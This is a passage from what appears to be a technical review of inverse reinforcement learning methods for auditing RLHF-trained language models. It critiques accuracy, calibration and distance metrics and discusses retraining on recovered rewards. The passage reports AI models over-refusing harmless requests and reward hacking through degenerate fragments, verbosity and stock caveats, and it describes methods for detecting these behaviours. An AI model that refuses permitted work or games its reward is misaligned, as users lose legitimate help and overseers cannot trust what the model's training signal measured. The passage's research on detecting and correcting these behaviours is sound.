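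Bou and colleagues instead measure how often the recovered reward scores the trained model's response above the starting model's. Even a perfect reward would not reach 100 per cent on this test. For the angry messages above, the trained model's reply is the rude one in 12 per cent of the pairs where the replies differ, so the reference reward would score 88 per cent on those pairs. An accuracy of 75 per cent is hard to judge without the reference reward's accuracy on the same pairs.

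They also describe the predicted probabilities as well calibrated, with a mean squared error of 0.053 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. But each wrong prediction should have a squared error of at least 0.25, so at 75 per cent accuracy the mean should be at least 0.062. The two figures must come from different calculations.

Both kinds of accuracy are less strict than the reward distances. They depend only on whether a score is above or below a threshold, or on which of two responses scores higher, and not on by how much. In RLHF the size of the difference between two responses' scores matters even for the optimal policy, because it determines how far training shifts the odds between them.

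### Agreement on scores

Beigi and colleagues compare the scores from recovered rewards directly with those from five reference rewards. Besides the rank correlations in the table, they report ordinary correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The recovered and reference rewards also share 89 to 93 per cent of the responses in their top tenths, which matters because training pushes towards high-scoring responses. The paper's introduction gives a rank correlation of at least 0.89 for every configuration, but only one of the five reaches 0.89 in the detailed results.

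A correlation over many prompts doesn't change when rewards are rescaled or all shifted by the same constant, but it can change when each prompt's rewards are shifted by a different constant. If the ordinary correlations stayed the same after subtracting each prompt's average score, they would correspond to EPIC distances of about 0.21 to 0.26. In the three-place world, the reward (1, 0, 0), which gives B and C the same value, is 0.26 from the reference.

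Patel and colleagues report a distance that they call STARC. They subtract the overall average from each set of scores, divide each set by the sum of its absolute values and add up the absolute differences between the two sets. For a single choice of response, the canonicalisation that Skalse and colleagues recommend would instead subtract each prompt's average. In the polite and rude example, with equal weight on the four replies, Patel and colleagues' formula gives a distance of 0.24 between the log-ratio reward and the reference, although the two are equivalent and their STARC distance is 0.

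Even so, the results are a reason for caution about using accuracy as a measure. F1 measures how well a reward separates toxic from non-toxic text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | F1 (higher is better) | Distance from the reference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on pairs that the toxicity labels show to be wrong | 0.757 | 0.628 |
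| Extra weight on pairs with a small or negative margin | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best classifier is farther from the reference than the standard method is. According to the paper's text, the self-supervised variant (last row) has the lowest distance, but the paper's results contradict this. The reward with the lowest distance used toxicity labels, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model may not have.

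Patel and colleagues also prove that their stricter constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit. A smaller set is an improvement only if the right reward is still in it, and the proof doesn't establish that.

All these measures use responses that people or the two models wrote, so they can miss errors on responses that neither model would normally produce. EPIC has the same problem when its coverage is narrow.

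### Training a new model on the recovered reward

Each of the four studies also trained a new model on the recovered reward. Beigi and colleagues used the same initial model and training settings as for the original. The average reference reward rose from 2.15 to 4.41, against 4.55 for the original trained model, which is 94 per cent of the original gain. GPT-4, used as a judge, chose the new model's responses 48 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no difference. Imitating the original model's responses gave a reward of 3.78. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, gave 4.52.

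AIRL's rewards failed a similar test in PointMaze. The KL penalty may explain the difference, because it keeps the new language model close to the starting model, and the recovered reward was trained on many of the starting model's responses. A robot policy trained from scratch has no starting model to stay close to.

The penalty doesn't always prevent *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. Bou and colleagues divided their data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote normal sentences and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the reference.

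Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the narrower posterior. The posterior was much narrower after five rounds than after one, while accuracy on pairs hardly changed, from 76.0 to 75.2 per cent, so accuracy would not have revealed the hacking. But the first-round reward was also learned from only a fifth of the data. Dividing the same data into rounds can't narrow an exact posterior, because Bayes' theorem gives the same result however the data are split. The improvement must come from the additional data or from approximations in the calculation.

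In Joselowitz and colleagues' study, the smaller model gave toxic responses 12.4 per cent of the time before RLHF, 6.7 per cent after training on the reference reward and 6.2 per cent after training on the recovered reward. The larger model's rates were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. The larger model's close match is weak evidence for the recovered reward, because training on the reference reward barely changed that model. Patel and colleagues reached a toxicity rate of about 6 per cent with their method and 9 per cent with standard IRL, compared with 4 per cent for the reference.

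Joselowitz and colleagues also tried IRL on models whose RLHF had failed, leaving their responses about as toxic as before. The reward recovered from the smaller model rated every test sentence non-toxic, and training on it raised the toxicity rate to 16.5 per cent. The method can only infer a reward from a change in behaviour, and RLHF had barely changed how these models behaved.

Like other rollout tests, these cover only one starting model and one training procedure, so they could miss errors that a different starting model or a weaker penalty would expose.

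### Using the recovered reward to find reward hacking

Beigi and colleagues then split each score from the recovered reward into contributions from individual features. They find these features by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the reward network's internal activity as a small number of active features. They compare each feature's contributions on known examples of hacking with its contributions on ordinary text, and treat the feature as suspect if it raises the reward on the hacked examples by at least two standard deviations more than usual.

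This method found 22 suspect features for a model that had learned to write too much, including ones for restating a point and adding needless caveats. It found 19 for an overcautious model, such as stock refusals. The combined contribution of the suspect features ranked a hacked response above a normal one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the type of hacking. The reward model's own score did so 68 to 72 per cent of the time, and simple rules such as response length did so 58 to 79 per cent of the time.

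The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking it is meant to detect, so it suits known kinds of hacking better than unknown ones. Comparing it with a classifier trained directly on those examples would be a harder test than comparing it with a length rule, and would show whether recovering the reward helps with detection.

Researchers can also use the decomposition to penalise the suspect features and retrain the model. This cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent.

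Bou and colleagues look for reward hacking without labelled examples, by checking where the posterior is uncertain. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward was higher for an affected response than for a normal one 86 to 88 per cent of the time, while a toxicity classifier did little better than chance at telling them apart. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a response's distance from the training data. That correlation follows largely from the model, because the variance of a linear reward with independent weights is a weighted sum of the squared features, which grows as a text becomes more unusual. Because the variance only flags unfamiliar text, it can't reveal mistakes the reward makes on familiar text.

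### Is the recovered reward the model's goal?

A language model can be said to have a goal in the way a taxi driver's routes have a cost function. The recovered reward ranks responses to new prompts, it can recreate most of the model's behaviour in another model, and editing it changes behaviour in the expected direction. Beigi and colleagues accept that they may not recover the exact training reward, but say that an audit needs only a reward that faithfully explains the change in behaviour.

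The log-ratio formula, however, gives a reward for any change to a model. If random noise were added to a model's parameters, β times the log ratio of the new to the old probabilities would be a reward for which the damaged model is exactly optimal. The existence of such a reward is therefore not evidence that the model has a goal. A simple reward would be better evidence if it were inferred from the model's responses to one kind of prompt and predicted its responses to very different kinds.

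The log ratio also leaves out what the model learned in earlier training. The model in the example answers friendly messages politely 98.5 per cent of the time, mainly because it already did so 90 per cent of the time at the start. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, found that earlier training can have a large effect. They asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and inferred how much weight the answers gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind. The choice of base model had a more lasting effect on these weights than the feedback data or the training algorithm.

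The weights also shifted when the prompt told a model to be informative or kind, and they shifted more than they did in people given the same goals. A reward that depends on the prompt can account for this shift, so the shift doesn't prove that the model has no stable goal. But a reward inferred under one set of instructions may be wrong under another.

Comparing a recovered reward with the reference shows whether IRL recovers what the engineers rewarded, but an auditor wants to know what the model learned, which can be different. If a model has learned only to avoid swear words, an accurately recovered reward would differ from a reference that also penalises polite insults, and the comparison would count this as an error. A more demanding test would train several models with the same reference, let some of them pick up a known shortcut, and check whether the recovered rewards can be used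 to tell them apart.
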